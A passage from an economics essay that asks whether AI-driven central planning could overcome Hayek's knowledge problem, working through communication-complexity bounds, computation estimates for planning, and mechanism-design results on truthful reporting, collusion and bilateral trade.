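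Retailing as a whole has also become more concentrated. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The share of the four largest firms rose from below 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. They also cite findings that companies which invest heavily in information technology grow larger.

The two company histories show that a headquarters can take over decisions that someone in the shop once had to make. The figures on concentration are weaker evidence, because they measure which firms make the sales, not who makes the decisions within them. A national chain could let every store manager set prices, and the owner of a small family firm could decide everything. Large chains may also have grown because they buy more cheaply. Most of this happened before the kind of AI the theory is about,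 and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not continue.

They also discuss several forces that would favour local decisions. Models trained on past data do worse on rare cases, where an experienced radiologist is most useful. Signals take time to travel, so a Mars rover has to act without waiting for Earth, and a trading program gains from running close to the exchange. Contracts between machines would be incomplete too, because the machines would create situations that nobody had foreseen. Laws may require human decisions, and people may want a human judge.

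Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. They may be right about rare cases, where more data and better learning should help. Better AI does less to remove delay and incomplete contracts, because these problems don't depend on humans being smarter than machines.

### From the franchise to the economy

Unlike a national planner, a franchise pays market prices for flour, rent and labour, and it can see whether customers leave for the café next door. Those prices let it measure v, λ and α in money. Mises made the same point about the state-owned firms of his day, which could calculate because they operated within a market economy. They also copied improvements from private firms. Walmart's success is therefore evidence only about central planning where market prices exist.

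If a chain plans badly, its rivals keep operating and its owners can compare results with them. A single plan for the whole economy has no such rivals. The model also takes the assets as given. Headquarters and managers may learn to run the café better, but nobody opens a new kind of business that makes cafés less popular. The model therefore covers existing knowledge that might pass from one party to another, but not knowledge that people have yet to discover. In the model, all three parties also agree on the ownership arrangement at the start, which a national planner can't count on.

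This doesn't rule out large-scale central planning, but if the threshold for λ is low enough in a franchise, we still learn little about whether a planner could do without the markets around it.

### "Such an AI would surely bury Hayek"

The economist Daron Acemoglu addressed the question in a 2023 essay, *Would AI-Enabled Centralized Control Work?*, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list among analyses similar in spirit to their own. Sandbu's column brought the question to more readers in 2026.

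*Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (Property and Freedom Society, 2026) quotes a Financial Times passage that makes the supporters' case with a hypothetical super-AI that has access to the data our devices record about every transaction. According to the passage, "such an AI would surely bury Hayek", but its more careful conclusion is that AI removes one of the strongest arguments against central planning.

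A transaction record is useful to a planner because somebody could have refused the deal at that price. If the plan assigns the goods instead, the records show only that people received what the AI sent them. Mises expected a new socialist state to get by for a while on its memory of the competitive economy, and then to have less and less to guide it as conditions changed. An AI trained on decades of market data would start with far better records, but they too would go out of date. It could avoid some of this by keeping a market in consumer goods, as Lange proposed, but it would still lack records of firms bidding against one another for steel, machines and land.

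In the same post, the writer Saifedean Ammous argues that Hayek is the wrong target. Following Mises, he says that the problem is the absence of property rights, because without an actual owner who gains or loses, nobody can calculate profit and loss with real opportunity costs (the value of the best use one gives up). The objection is sound to the extent that owners have a reason to get their estimates right. But a computer can work out opportunity costs from good enough data, whoever owns the assets, so the objection doesn't show that calculation is impossible. Property rights add a reason to produce good data, which is a question about incentives.

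The best-known recent statement on Hayek's side is *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published in July 2026 by the AI company Thinking Machines. It argues that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and that a centralised intelligence would face the same difficulty. This argument also supports the company's business, which is making tools for customers who want to adapt AI models to their own knowledge. Still, the statement is more careful than many critics, since it accepts that intelligence alone is enough in chess and mathematics, where people can state the goal and no information is hidden. The blogger DBx (2026) quoted it with approval and added that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can.

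The abacus comparison fails because an abacus doesn't learn from examples. The critics' strict claim, that no AI could ever hold the relevant knowledge, assumes that the useful part of what people know will always be out of reach. Walmart's headquarters already holds a good deal of what Hayek thought only the person on the spot could know. A centre also needs only enough of this knowledge to do better than the alternative. For a port timetable or a delivery network, where the options are mostly known and the results are easy to measure, I see no good reason to think a centre can't acquire it.

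The critics have a stronger case when people have to keep producing the knowledge. Thinking Machines mentions that Toyota, already expert at automation, brought craftsmen back to its production line in 2014 to develop skills and teach the machines. A central AI that learned from craftsmen and then replaced them would have an excellent record of how they worked, but only up to the time they left. It might then make discoveries of its own, perhaps better ones, but past records can't show whether it would. A fair trial would give an AI planner and a set of competing firms the same resources in a trade where tastes and techniques change, and check after several years which had come up with more things that people wanted.

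## How much must be communicated and calculated

Even if tacit knowledge were not a problem and every agent knew its own values and reported them honestly, the centre would still have to receive the reports and work out the best plan. Economists and computer scientists have measured how hard these two tasks can get, and many of their results also apply to markets.

### The shortest message that works

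Hayek admired prices because they let each user of tin act on so few facts. In the 1970s and early 1980s the economists Leonid Hurwicz, Kenneth Mount, Stanley Reiter and James Jordan turned this idea into theorems. They asked how many numbers a mechanism needs to confirm that an outcome is Pareto-efficient and leaves nobody worse off than before trading.

In this set-up, somebody posts a list of numbers, and each agent checks it against its own private information and answers yes or no. If everyone answers yes, the list must describe an efficient outcome. The theorems are about how short the list can be if this test has to work whatever the agents' preferences are.

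A market's list contains prices and trades. Suppose n agents exchange L goods. One good can serve as money, which leaves L − 1 prices. Each agent's trade has L quantities, but its purchases must cost as much as its sales bring in, so L − 1 quantities determine the last one. Total purchases must also equal total sales, so the trades of n − 1 agents determine the remaining agent's trade. That makes

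(L − 1) + (n − 1)(L − 1) = n(L − 1)

numbers, or 4,900 for 100 agents and 50 goods. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, sums up the theorems: under classical conditions no mechanism can manage with fewer numbers, and only competitive prices achieve the minimum. (The theorems rule out tricks such as interleaving the digits of two numbers to make one.) Full disclosure would take far more. Even if a simple formula with a term for each good, its square and each pair of goods described an agent's preferences, it would have 1,325 coefficients, or 132,500 for all 100 agents.

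Only 49 of the 4,900 numbers are prices, and the rest are quantities. This is consistent with *Against Hayek* (2007), in which Cockshott and Cottrell, two advocates of computerised planning, complain that Hayek overlooked how much firms learn from orders. They suggest comparing how many prices a supermarket changes in a day with how many orders it sends to its warehouse.

The theorems establish how many numbers must be communicated to confirm an efficient outcome. Finding one may take many more, since Walras's auctioneer might call out many wrong prices first. The theorems also don't show that a centre must do worse than a market. A central optimiser could announce shadow prices and ask each agent what it would trade at them, using messages as short as the market's. But the theorems do show that the centre can't guarantee efficiency with fewer numbers than the market uses.

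The classical conditions are convexity and the absence of externalities. Convexity means, roughly, that goods come in any amount, people like mixtures at least as much as extremes, and production has no economies of scale. If a factory's smoke bothers 99 neighbours, an efficient plan depends on how much the smoke harms each of them, and ordinary prices don't reflect that harm. The list may then need 99 more numbers for this one externality. Without convexity, there may be no prices that support an efficient plan.

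### A billion bundles

Suppose the loading dock has two free slots. Firm A needs both and would pay $3,000 for the pair, but one alone is worthless to it. Firm B needs only one and would pay $2,000 for either. Total value is highest if A gets both. But to keep B from buying, each slot must cost at least $2,000, and the pair would then cost at least $4,000, which is more than A will pay, so no price per slot leads to the best outcome.

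Prices for bundles can lead agents to the optimum even when prices for single items can't. If the dock charges $2,500 for either slot alone and also $2,500 for the pair, A buys the pair and B buys nothing. Two slots require only three bundle prices, but thirty items require 2³⁰ − 1, or 1,073,741,823.

The computer scientist Noam Nisan and the economist Ilya Segal proved in 2006 that the communication needed to find the best division of items can grow exponentially with the number of items, however the agents communicate. This can happen with only two agents. In their worst case, each agent values any bundle with fewer than half the items at 0 and any bundle with more than half at 1. A bundle with exactly half the items may be worth 0 or 1, with no pattern. With 30 items, there are 155,117,520 possible bundles of 15, and the agents may have to exchange at least one bit for each of them to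 be sure of finding the best division.

For 30 items, the minimum is only about 19 megabytes, which a phone can send in seconds. Valuing the bundles is harder, because an agent that appraised one every second would take almost five years. With 60 items, sending the valuations also becomes impractical, because the minimum rises to about 15,000 terabytes.

The bound applies to markets and auctions as well as to a central AI, because it counts only the bits agents exchange, not how they are processed. Nisan and Segal also proved that any communication that finds an efficient allocation reveals prices that support it. For general preferences, that means a price for every bundle. A market with one price per item needs much less communication, but it can't guarantee an efficient outcome.

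Real preferences usually have some pattern. If the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values, each agent needs to send only 30 numbers. If pairs of items can also be worth more or less together than separately, 465 numbers are enough. Item prices work again if the items are strict substitutes, meaning that raising the price of one never makes an agent want less of another. A centre with good records may also be able to guess most values and ask only about the doubtful ones.

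Accepting less than the optimum can also reduce communication. A mechanism could sell all 30 items together to the agent who values the whole lot most, which requires only one number from each agent. With n agents, this achieves at least 1/n of the highest possible total value, because no agent values its share of the best allocation more than the whole lot. The guarantee is only a third for three agents, and Nisan and Segal showed that guaranteeing more for arbitrary preferences again takes exponential communication. Under the reasonable restriction that each extra item adds less value the more an agent already has, giving the items out one at a time to whoever gains most guarantees at least half the maximum.

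### Does every pair have to talk?

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studied how much communication N agents need to agree on M objectives. Each objective has a value that depends on the state of the world, and each agent has its own estimate of that value. The agents agree if, with probability above 1 − δ, their estimates differ by no more than ε. Nayebi's lower bound on the bits they need is of order

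M N² log(1/ε)

The N² matters most here because agreement among ten times as many agents would take a hundred times as much work.

1. For each objective, give every agent a random whole number from a range of K possible values. The agents want to estimate the sum of these numbers divided by 2K.
2. Consider two agents, and treat everyone else's numbers as known. If one agent sends the other t bits about its number, the chance that their estimates come within ε of each other is at most 2ε × 2ᵗ.
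3. For this chance to reach 1 − δ, t must be at least log₂((1 − δ)/2ε). The pair therefore needs on the order of log(1/ε) bits.
4. Multiply by the N(N − 1)/2 pairs and by the M objectives.

Multiplying by the number of pairs assumes that each pair needs its own bits, but one message can serve many pairs. If one agent acts as a hub, the others can send it their numbers, each rounded so that it adds an error of at most ε/N to the result. The hub then adds up the numbers and sends back the total. This takes about 2N log₂(N/ε) bits per objective, so the N² bound fails for the example that is supposed to prove it. With 1,000 agents and ε = 0.01, the hub method takes about 33,000 bits, while the count by pairs gives about 3.3 million.

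A weaker lower bound still holds. For each agent, we can treat all the others as a single agent, and the two-agent argument then requires it to exchange about log(1/ε) bits with them. The total number of bits must therefore grow at least in proportion to M N log(1/ε).

An earlier theorem, from Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement*, supports the same conclusion. Like Nayebi's example, it assumes that the agents have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same evidence. Aaronson proved that N agents can agree pairwise after on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages, where d is the greatest number of steps between any two agents in the network. With a hub, d is 2, so the number of messages grows only in proportion to N.

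Agents with different priors may have a harder time. Nayebi gives a protocol for them that takes at most on the order of M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states of the world in a task. With thirty yes-or-no facts, D is about a billion. This is an upper bound for one protocol, and a better one might need far fewer messages.

Agents may need to do a lot of computation even when they communicate little. Aaronson describes a way for agents with limited computing power to imitate perfect reasoners, but it takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he concedes that it is not practical.

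### Linear programming

Once the reports are in, the centre has to calculate. Many planning problems fit the form of a linear programme, in which the score and the limits are all weighted sums. Suppose a plant makes pumps worth 5 points each and valves worth 4. A pump takes 2 tonnes of steel and an hour of work, and a valve takes 1 tonne and an hour. The plant has 100 tonnes and 80 hours, so it must

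maximise 5p + 4v, where 2p + v ≤ 100, p + v ≤ 80, and neither p nor v is negative

A linear programme that has a best plan always has one at a corner of the feasible region, where several limits meet. Making only pumps scores 250, and making only valves scores 320. Making 20 pumps and 60 valves uses all the steel and hours and scores 340. The calculation also produces a shadow price for each resource, which is how much one more unit would raise the best score. The shadow price is 1 for a tonne of steel and 3 for an hour.

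Linear programmes are relatively easy to solve because some small change will improve any plan that isn't the global optimum, so a computer can keep improving the plan until it reaches that optimum. But the time this takes depends heavily on the method. Ova considers a problem with 10 billion variables on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. Under the classical estimate, in which the work grows as the 3.5th power of the number of variables, the machine would need about 3 billion years. Under the best known theoretical bound, a power of roughly 2.37, it would need about six days.

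### The 480 trillion equations

Engelhardt (2013), in *Central Planning's Computation Problem*, argued that planning would fail even if the planner knew everything. He left out production and considered a computer that knew everyone's preferences and had to divide 80,000 consumer goods among 6 billion people so as to maximise total utility. This requires one equation for each combination of good and person, or 480 trillion in total. He assumed the computer would solve them by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time and takes about ⅔N³ operations for N equations. The 500 fastest supercomputers of 2013 would together have needed 10.5 quintillion years. Valentin Boboc, an economist at the British free-market think tank IEA, uses this figure in an article against AI planning.

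In *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, Cottrell (2021) replied that Gaussian elimination is the wrong method and can't ensure that nobody receives a negative amount. He proposed starting with equal shares and repeatedly moving each good from people who would benefit less than average from a little more of it to people who would benefit more than average. Each round takes time proportional to the number of people times the number of goods, and in his tests three or four rounds were enough. His desktop computer handled 10,000 people and 10,000 goods in about a minute, and he estimated that a supercomputer could solve Engelhardt's full problem in about five minutes.

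In *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, Cwik and Engelhardt (2023) accepted that an iterative method is much faster. They objected that Cottrell had treated each good separately, although a baseball bat is worth more to someone who has a ball. Even after adding such interactions, they estimated that the 2013 supercomputers could solve the original problem in about eight minutes, so the estimate of quintillions of years came from the solution method.

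They then scaled the problem up to 8.2 billion consumers and the 373 million products sold on Amazon, and calculated that a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need 108,529 years. This is inconsistent with the eight minutes they gave for the original problem. By their scaling rule, the larger problem takes about 30 million times as much work, and the new machine is about four times as fast, so it should need a little over 100 years. If 108,529 years is correct, the original problem should have taken nearly six days.

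Both figures also assume that every product interacts with every other product for every person, but few people's taste for a novel depends on which phone case they own. If each product interacted with only 100 others, even the 108,529 years would shrink to about 11 days. A more serious worry is that interactions can create false peaks, where no small change improves the outcome but a larger one would. Someone with neither a bat nor a ball gains little from receiving just one, so a method that makes only small improvements may never give them both.

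### Mostly empty tables

Cockshott and Cottrell's argument about production predates Engelhardt's paper and concerns a different calculation. To work out how much of each product an economy must make, planners can use an input-output table, which lists how much of each product goes into making every other product. A table for a million products has a trillion entries, and solving it by elimination would have taken a 1980s supercomputer more than a century. But *A startling quotation from Engels*, a mailing-list post on Cottrell's website, reproduces the observation that such a table is "mostly blanks", because a typical product has tens or at most hundreds of direct inputs. With 100 inputs per product, only 100 million of the entries are filled in.

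Planners can then solve the table by successive approximation. Suppose making a tonne of steel uses up 0.2 tonnes of steel, and the plan calls for 100 tonnes to be left over. Planners start with an output of 100 tonnes. Making 100 tonnes uses up 20, so they raise output to 120. Making 120 uses up 24, so they raise it to 124, then to 124.8, approaching the exact answer of 125. Each round cuts the error by four-fifths. Cockshott and Cottrell explain that the method converges in any viable economy, because such an economy produces more than it uses up. Fifty rounds on the million-product table would take about 10 billion operations, or less than a minute on the same machine.

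Samothrakis (2020) simulated such a system in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* and concluded that an ordinary computer could plan 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods. He also let each factory's input needs vary with its output, as they do when a bigger batch needs less labour per unit. A real economy has far more products. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* cites an estimate of 12 million in the Soviet economy. But when the tables are mostly empty, the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of products, so this is not an obvious barrier.

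However, successive approximation only finds the output needed to meet given targets with given production methods. It doesn't show which targets would score highest or whether to use steel or aluminium. To choose among methods, the planner needs at least a linear programme, and real factories often don't fit one. Samothrakis's method finds the global optimum only if the problem is convex.

### When a problem is NP-hard

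If opening the plant's pump line costs 30 points however many pumps it makes, the old best plan scores only 310, so the plant should close the line and make 80 valves for 320. With one such line, the centre can compare the best plan with the line open to the best plan with it closed. With 40 lines, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations of open and closed lines, and testing small changes to the current plan may not reveal that a very different combination is better.

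Problems of this kind are generally NP-hard, which means they are at least as difficult as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as finding a timetable without clashes. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Ova regards this as a better argument against computing an optimal plan than counting equations, because fixed costs and economies of scale are common in the industries that matter most to a planner.

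NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, however, and modern solvers handle many large practical ones. American regulators, for example, used such solvers to reassign television channels. Some problems also have fast algorithms with an approximation guarantee, which is a proven limit on how far the answer can fall short of the optimum.

Federated learning, in which several data owners train a shared AI model without pooling their raw data, provides an example. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) suppose that each agent pays for the samples it labels and wants the model to be accurate on its own kind of data. They prove that finding the cheapest plan that satisfies every agent is NP-hard, even for a planner who knows all the agents' data and costs and can tell each agent how many samples to provide. Just checking whether a given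 number of samples is enough is NP-hard even with a single agent, so the difficulty doesn't come from coordinating many agents.

A linear programme nevertheless gets close. The training data must rule out every candidate model that is too inaccurate for some agent. The chance that no sample exposes a bad candidate is a product with one factor for each sample, so its logarithm is a weighted sum of the agents' sample numbers, which a linear programme can handle. If H is the number of candidate models and δ the accepted chance of failure, the plan costs at most

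1 + log H / log(1/δ)

times the minimum. With 1,000 candidates and a 1% chance of failure, that is 2.5 times. But the planner may need up to H² numbers from each agent, which here is a million.

Without a planner, agents can settle into an equilibrium that uses far more samples than necessary. Suppose the model must learn two facts, and 98% of Alice's samples show the first while 98% of Bob's show the second. If each labels one sample, they cover both facts with about 96% probability. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs about 150 samples to be 95% sure of seeing both. This is an equilibrium, because Bob already gets what he wants and Alice can't label fewer without falling below 95%. A better equilibrium also exists in this case, but Procaccia and colleagues prove that in other cases even the best equilibrium requires many times as many samples as the optimum, and that this ratio grows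 without limit as the required accuracy rises.

### Approximate plans and approximate markets

Ova points out that markets don't solve the planner's optimisation problem either, and therefore contrasts an optimum that no planner can compute with an approximation that markets can compute. But a planner can also approximate the optimum, so the fair comparison is between the planner's approximation and the market's.

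People can easily make an unequal comparison between Engelhardt's problem and what markets do. As Cottrell notes, no market maximises total utility, because a market gives more to people who have more money. A market may not even be able to reach an equilibrium, since computer scientists have proved that finding equilibrium prices is intractable for some kinds of preferences.

Cwik and Engelhardt say the market divides the computation, so that each participant solves a small part of the problem. Cockshott and Cottrell answer that if a large group of people can compute something together, a computer can too. That is correct, and a centre can also divide the work among thousands of processors. But it doesn't show whether the centre could get the data or finish in time.

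Neither central planning nor separate choice is better in every problem. On roads with linear delays, a computer can find the best routes efficiently, and drivers who choose for themselves take at most a third longer in total. In the federated-learning problem, a planner can keep the cost within 2.5 times the minimum, whereas the cost has no such limit when agents choose separately. But those agents couldn't pay each other for data, so the result doesn't show that a planner would beat a market for data. With many indivisible items and arbitrary preferences, neither a planner nor a market can guarantee a good allocation without an enormous amount of communication.

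Unlike a market, a central optimiser can often put a limit on how far its plan falls short of the optimum. Many solvers produce a plan together with an upper limit on the best possible score. If the plan scores 97 and the limit is 100, the plan is within about 3% of the optimum, even if the solver has not found the optimum itself. This guarantee covers only the problem as the centre has written it down, and it holds only if the agents' reports are true. Approximate plans can also give agents new reasons to lie in their reports.

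A guarantee that a plan is close to optimal also goes out of date. If orders change every hour and the calculation takes a day, a plan within 1% of yesterday's optimum may do worse than a market 10% away from today's. A port that publishes its timetable a week ahead has a week to calculate, but a taxi dispatcher has only a few seconds.

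## Getting self-interested agents to report truthfully

Even a perfect calculation can produce the wrong plan if an agent lies. At the loading dock, firm B values timetable Z at $6,000 and Y at $2,000. If all three firms tell the truth, Y wins with a total value of $17,000 to Z's $12,000. If B claims that Z is worth $12,000, Z's total rises to $18,000, and the centre, which has no way of detecting the lie, picks Z. B gains $4,000, but the three firms together lose $5,000.

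A mechanism is incentive-compatible when truthful reporting serves each agent's own interest. Adding up the reports and choosing the highest total fails this test.

### The revelation principle

A theorem called the revelation principle seems to favour central optimisation. It holds that for any equilibrium outcome under any set of rules, a central mediator could produce the same outcome with a mechanism in which everyone reports honestly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the philosopher Allan Gibbard with the first version, in 1973, and several economists independently extended it over the next few years.

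Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes a seller who values an object at either $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at either $20 or $100. Each possibility is equally likely, and each trader knows only their own value. A mediator asks for both values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between them. If the buyer is honest, a seller with a value of $0 expects to make $30 by telling the truth and $45 by claiming $80. In one equilibrium the seller therefore always claims $80, the buyer is honest, and they trade at $90 whenever the buyer's value is $100.

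The mediator can get the same result with truthful reports by ignoring the seller's report and selling the object at $90 if the buyer reports $100. The seller no longer has a reason to lie, because this rule already does what the lie would have done. The same method works for any market or negotiation, so a central mechanism can match their results, but it may also have the same faults. In this example, a seller who values the object at $0 still fails to sell it to a buyer who values it at $20.

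The principle assumes that agents can tell the centre everything relevant without effort, which is unrealistic for an agent with a billion bundles to value. It also assumes that the centre keeps reports confidential and then does what it promised. Keeping that promise is hard for an optimiser. In Myerson's example, the plan that loses the fewest worthwhile trades always lets the $0 seller trade with the $100 buyer. If only one of them is that eager, the plan allows the trade five times out of six, at a price that gives the eager trader a $20 profit. The occasional refusals remove the incentive to lie. Without them, the $0 seller would expect $35 from telling the truth and $40 from lying; with them, the seller expects $33.33 either way. So the centre has to refuse some trades that it knows would benefit both sides. An AI that always picked the best outcome after reading the reports would allow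 those trades, and sellers who foresaw this would lie.

*Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, reports the criticism that the revelation principle assumes agents have unlimited computing power. In some cases, a mechanism that gives agents a reason to lie does at least as well as any truthful one, and does better if agents can't work out their best lie. A mechanism with a truthful equilibrium may also have worse equilibria, according to *Popular information*, the Nobel committee's summary of the 2007 economics prize.

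### Choosing without payments

B could exaggerate because the centre asked for dollar amounts. If the centre asks for rankings instead, firms can't exaggerate amounts, but they can still lie about their order of preference. Suppose each firm gives two points to its favourite timetable and one to its second choice. If all the firms rank truthfully, Z gets 4 points, X gets 3 and Y gets 2. Firm A's favourite is Y, but if A ranks X first, X ties with Z at 4 points. If the centre breaks ties alphabetically, X wins, and A gets $4,000 instead of nothing.

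No cleverer points system can prevent this altogether. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that picks one of three or more outcomes from agents' rankings, when those rankings could be anything. Every such rule has at least one of these defects: one agent always gets its favourite, some outcome can never win, or some agent can sometimes gain by lying. (Arrow's better-known theorem concerns a different difficulty, which arises even when everyone is honest.)

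The centre can avoid the theorem's limit if it knows something about the agents' preferences beforehand. When the timetables are ordered Y, X, Z, each firm likes a timetable less the further it is from the firm's favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The centre can then line up the three favourites (Y, Z and Z) and choose the middle one, which is Z. No firm can gain by lying, but the total value is 12 instead of 17, because the middle favourite doesn't reflect how much more A cares. The centre also can't force preferences to be single-peaked. As Conitzer and Walsh point out, rejecting votes that don't fit just compels people to misreport.

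Another truthful method is to pick a firm at random and let it choose the outcome. At the dock, this gives an average total of 13.67. With three or more outcomes and unrestricted preferences, this is the only truthful method based on rankings that guarantees a Pareto-efficient result.

Some researchers have instead tried to make successful lies hard to compute. For several voting rules, finding one is NP-hard. I wouldn't rely on this against capable AI agents, because NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. Friedgut, Keller and colleagues proved that with three alternatives, even a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to a choice between only two alternatives.

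### Charging agents for the harm they cause

Payments make it possible to choose Y while keeping the firms honest. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the loss its presence causes the others. The table gives the amounts at the dock in thousands of dollars.

| | Best total for the other two if the firm were absent | Their total under Y | Payment |
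|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 12 (Z) | 5 | 7 |
| Firm B | 15 (Y) | 15 | 0 |
| Firm C | 14 (Y) | 14 | 0 |

A pays 7 because B and C would have chosen Z without A. It still keeps 5 of its 12. B and C pay nothing because their reports don't change the decision.

If B now claims that Z is worth 12, Z wins again. The others get 6 under Z but could have had 15 without B, so B must pay 9. B ends up with 6 − 9 = −3, compared with 2 for telling the truth.

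To see why honesty always works, write out what agent i is left with when the centre picks outcome x:

uᵢ(x) + (others' reported value of x) − (others' best total without i)

Agent i can't influence the last term. If i reports truthfully, the centre maximises exactly the sum of the first two terms, so i can't gain by lying. This holds whatever the others report, whereas the traders in Myerson's best plan should be honest only if they expect each other to be honest. The payment works like a toll on Pigou's second road, since it makes each agent pay for the loss it causes the others.

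*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) applies payments of this type to teams of AI agents without asking them to report their costs. The planner computes how much a small change in each agent's action would help or harm the system, and pays or charges the agent accordingly. Each agent weighs the payment or charge against its own private cost, and the agents' best choices together produce the global optimum. The planner has to know the system's full objective, and the guarantee requires continuous actions and a convex problem. The planner is a rule-maker in this scheme, because the agents choose their own actions.

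### Leftover money and collusion

Suppose the landlord returns firm A's $7,000 to the three firms in equal shares of about $2,333. B can now gain by reporting that Z is worth $10,000. Y still wins, by $17,000 to $16,000, but A's charge rises from $7,000 to $11,000 and B's share rises to about $3,667. If C does the same, the reported total for Z reaches $20,000 and the wrong timetable wins.

The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that this problem is general. When agents' values could be anything, no mechanism can always choose the outcome with the highest total value, make honest reporting each agent's best choice whatever the others report, and have payments that add up to zero. Grassi gives up on balancing the budget. The centre could give the money it collects to somebody outside the group, but the group then loses it. If the landlord keeps it, he profits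 when the firms disagree, so he has a reason to offer them timetables they will fight over.

Collusion is a worse problem. If B and C both report that Z is worth 20, Z wins. Neither firm pays anything, because the other's report alone would still make Z win. Each receives 6 instead of the 2 and 3 they would get under Y. The true total value falls from 17 to 12, and A gets nothing. The agreement is fairly stable, because neither firm gains by breaking it. If C told the truth, it would still get Z without paying, although B would have to pay 9.

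One firm may be able to do this alone. If B can register a shell company as a fourth tenant, B and the shell company can both report 20 for Z, and neither pays. A landlord can check who his tenants are, but this could be much harder for a centre that coordinates AI agents, since one owner can run many copies under different names.

### The same limit on private bargaining

Replacing central optimisation with private bargaining doesn't remove the problem of private information. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller with one object and a single possible buyer. Each knows only their own value, either can walk away, and nobody outside adds money. They proved that if the two ranges of possible values overlap, no bargaining procedure can ensure that the two trade whenever the buyer values the object more, and only then.

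Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer's value is higher half the time, by 1/3 on average, so perfect trading would yield an expected gain of 1/6. A VCG mechanism would achieve this by charging the buyer the seller's value and paying the seller the buyer's value. The centre would then lose the entire gain on every trade, for an expected loss of 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that every efficient mechanism needs at least that large an expected subsidy.

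Without a subsidy, the best mechanism allows trade only when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. A difference of d between the two values has density 1 − d, so the expected gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. This is about 84% of the maximum, even though 44% of the worthwhile trades don't happen, because the missed trades are the ones with the smallest gains.

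| Arrangement | When they trade | Expected gain | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's values are known | Buyer's value is higher | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best mechanism without subsidy | Buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Seller's value is below 1/2 and buyer's is above | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises own profit | Buyer's value is higher by at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

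The two traders can get 84% of the possible gains without a sophisticated centre. Each writes down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In one equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for ⅔s + ¼ and a buyer with value b offers ⅔b + 1/12. Both misstate their values, but no unsubsidised mechanism can do better. Even a fixed price, which each trader simply accepts or rejects, gets 75% in this example. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows more generally that traders with private information can still get at least half the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

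The last row shows why it matters who runs the centre. A profit-seeking broker who controls the only channel blocks many trades that the best mechanism would allow. The 50% includes the broker's own profit.

Personal AI agents of the kind Krier expects could make haggling almost effortless, but the limit would remain because it comes from what each side doesn't know. A centre with the authority to stop traders from walking away has an advantage, because some mechanisms then allow efficient trade without a subsidy, although a trader who knows their own value may expect to lose by taking part. The proof of the limit also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader however much money they have and whether or not they own the object. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops this assumption and finds cases where efficient trade is possible.

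Ownership also affects whether managers report honestly. In another of Myerson's examples, a project costs 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds. It succeeds half the time under a competent manager and a quarter of the time under an incompetent one, and only the manager knows which kind they are. If the state owns the project and pays the normal wage either way, an incompetent manager gains nothing by claiming to be competent. If investors compete to finance managers, the profits go to the managers, so incompetent ones have a reason to pretend to be competent. Myerson counts this as a potential advantage of socialism. But managers without a stake in the project also have less reason to work hard, which matters once the centre needs people to carry out its plan.

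### How approximate plans reward lying

VCG's guarantee depends on the centre finding the true optimum of the reported values. If the centre uses an approximation, lying can pay again.

Suppose the dock has millions of possible timetables, including X, Y and Z, and the centre saves time by discarding any that some firm values below $3,000. It discards Y because B values it at $2,000, and Z because A values it at $0, then picks X. It charges B $7,000, because A and C get $8,000 under X and could have had $15,000 without B. B values X at $4,000, so telling the truth leaves it with a net loss of $3,000. If B instead reports a value of $3,000 for Y, the timetable it likes least, the centre considers Y and picks it. B then pays nothing and keeps $2,000, which is $5,000 better than its result from telling the truth.

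Here B's lie raises the true total from 12 to 17, because VCG payments reward B for raising the total and the shortcut had missed the highest one. But the centre can't rely on lies to help, because each agent has to guess how the algorithm works and how others will try to steer it. If several guess wrong at once, the approximation guarantee applies only to the problem described by their false reports, which differs from the real one.

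A centre can keep agents honest by choosing a limited set of plans before it sees any reports and then finding the exact optimum within that set. At the dock, it could announce that it will consider only X and Y. VCG then works as before, although the set may exclude the best plan. Designers can also tailor payments to a particular approximation. Procaccia and colleagues do this for the federated-learning problem, where an agent might misdescribe its data so that the planner asks it for fewer samples. Their planner reimburses each agent exactly what its samples cost. An agent therefore saves nothing by providing fewer samples and loses nothing by reporting honestly, even though the plan is only approximately the cheapest. But somebody has to fund the reimbursements, and the planner has to know what each sample costs.

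### When good results raise the next target

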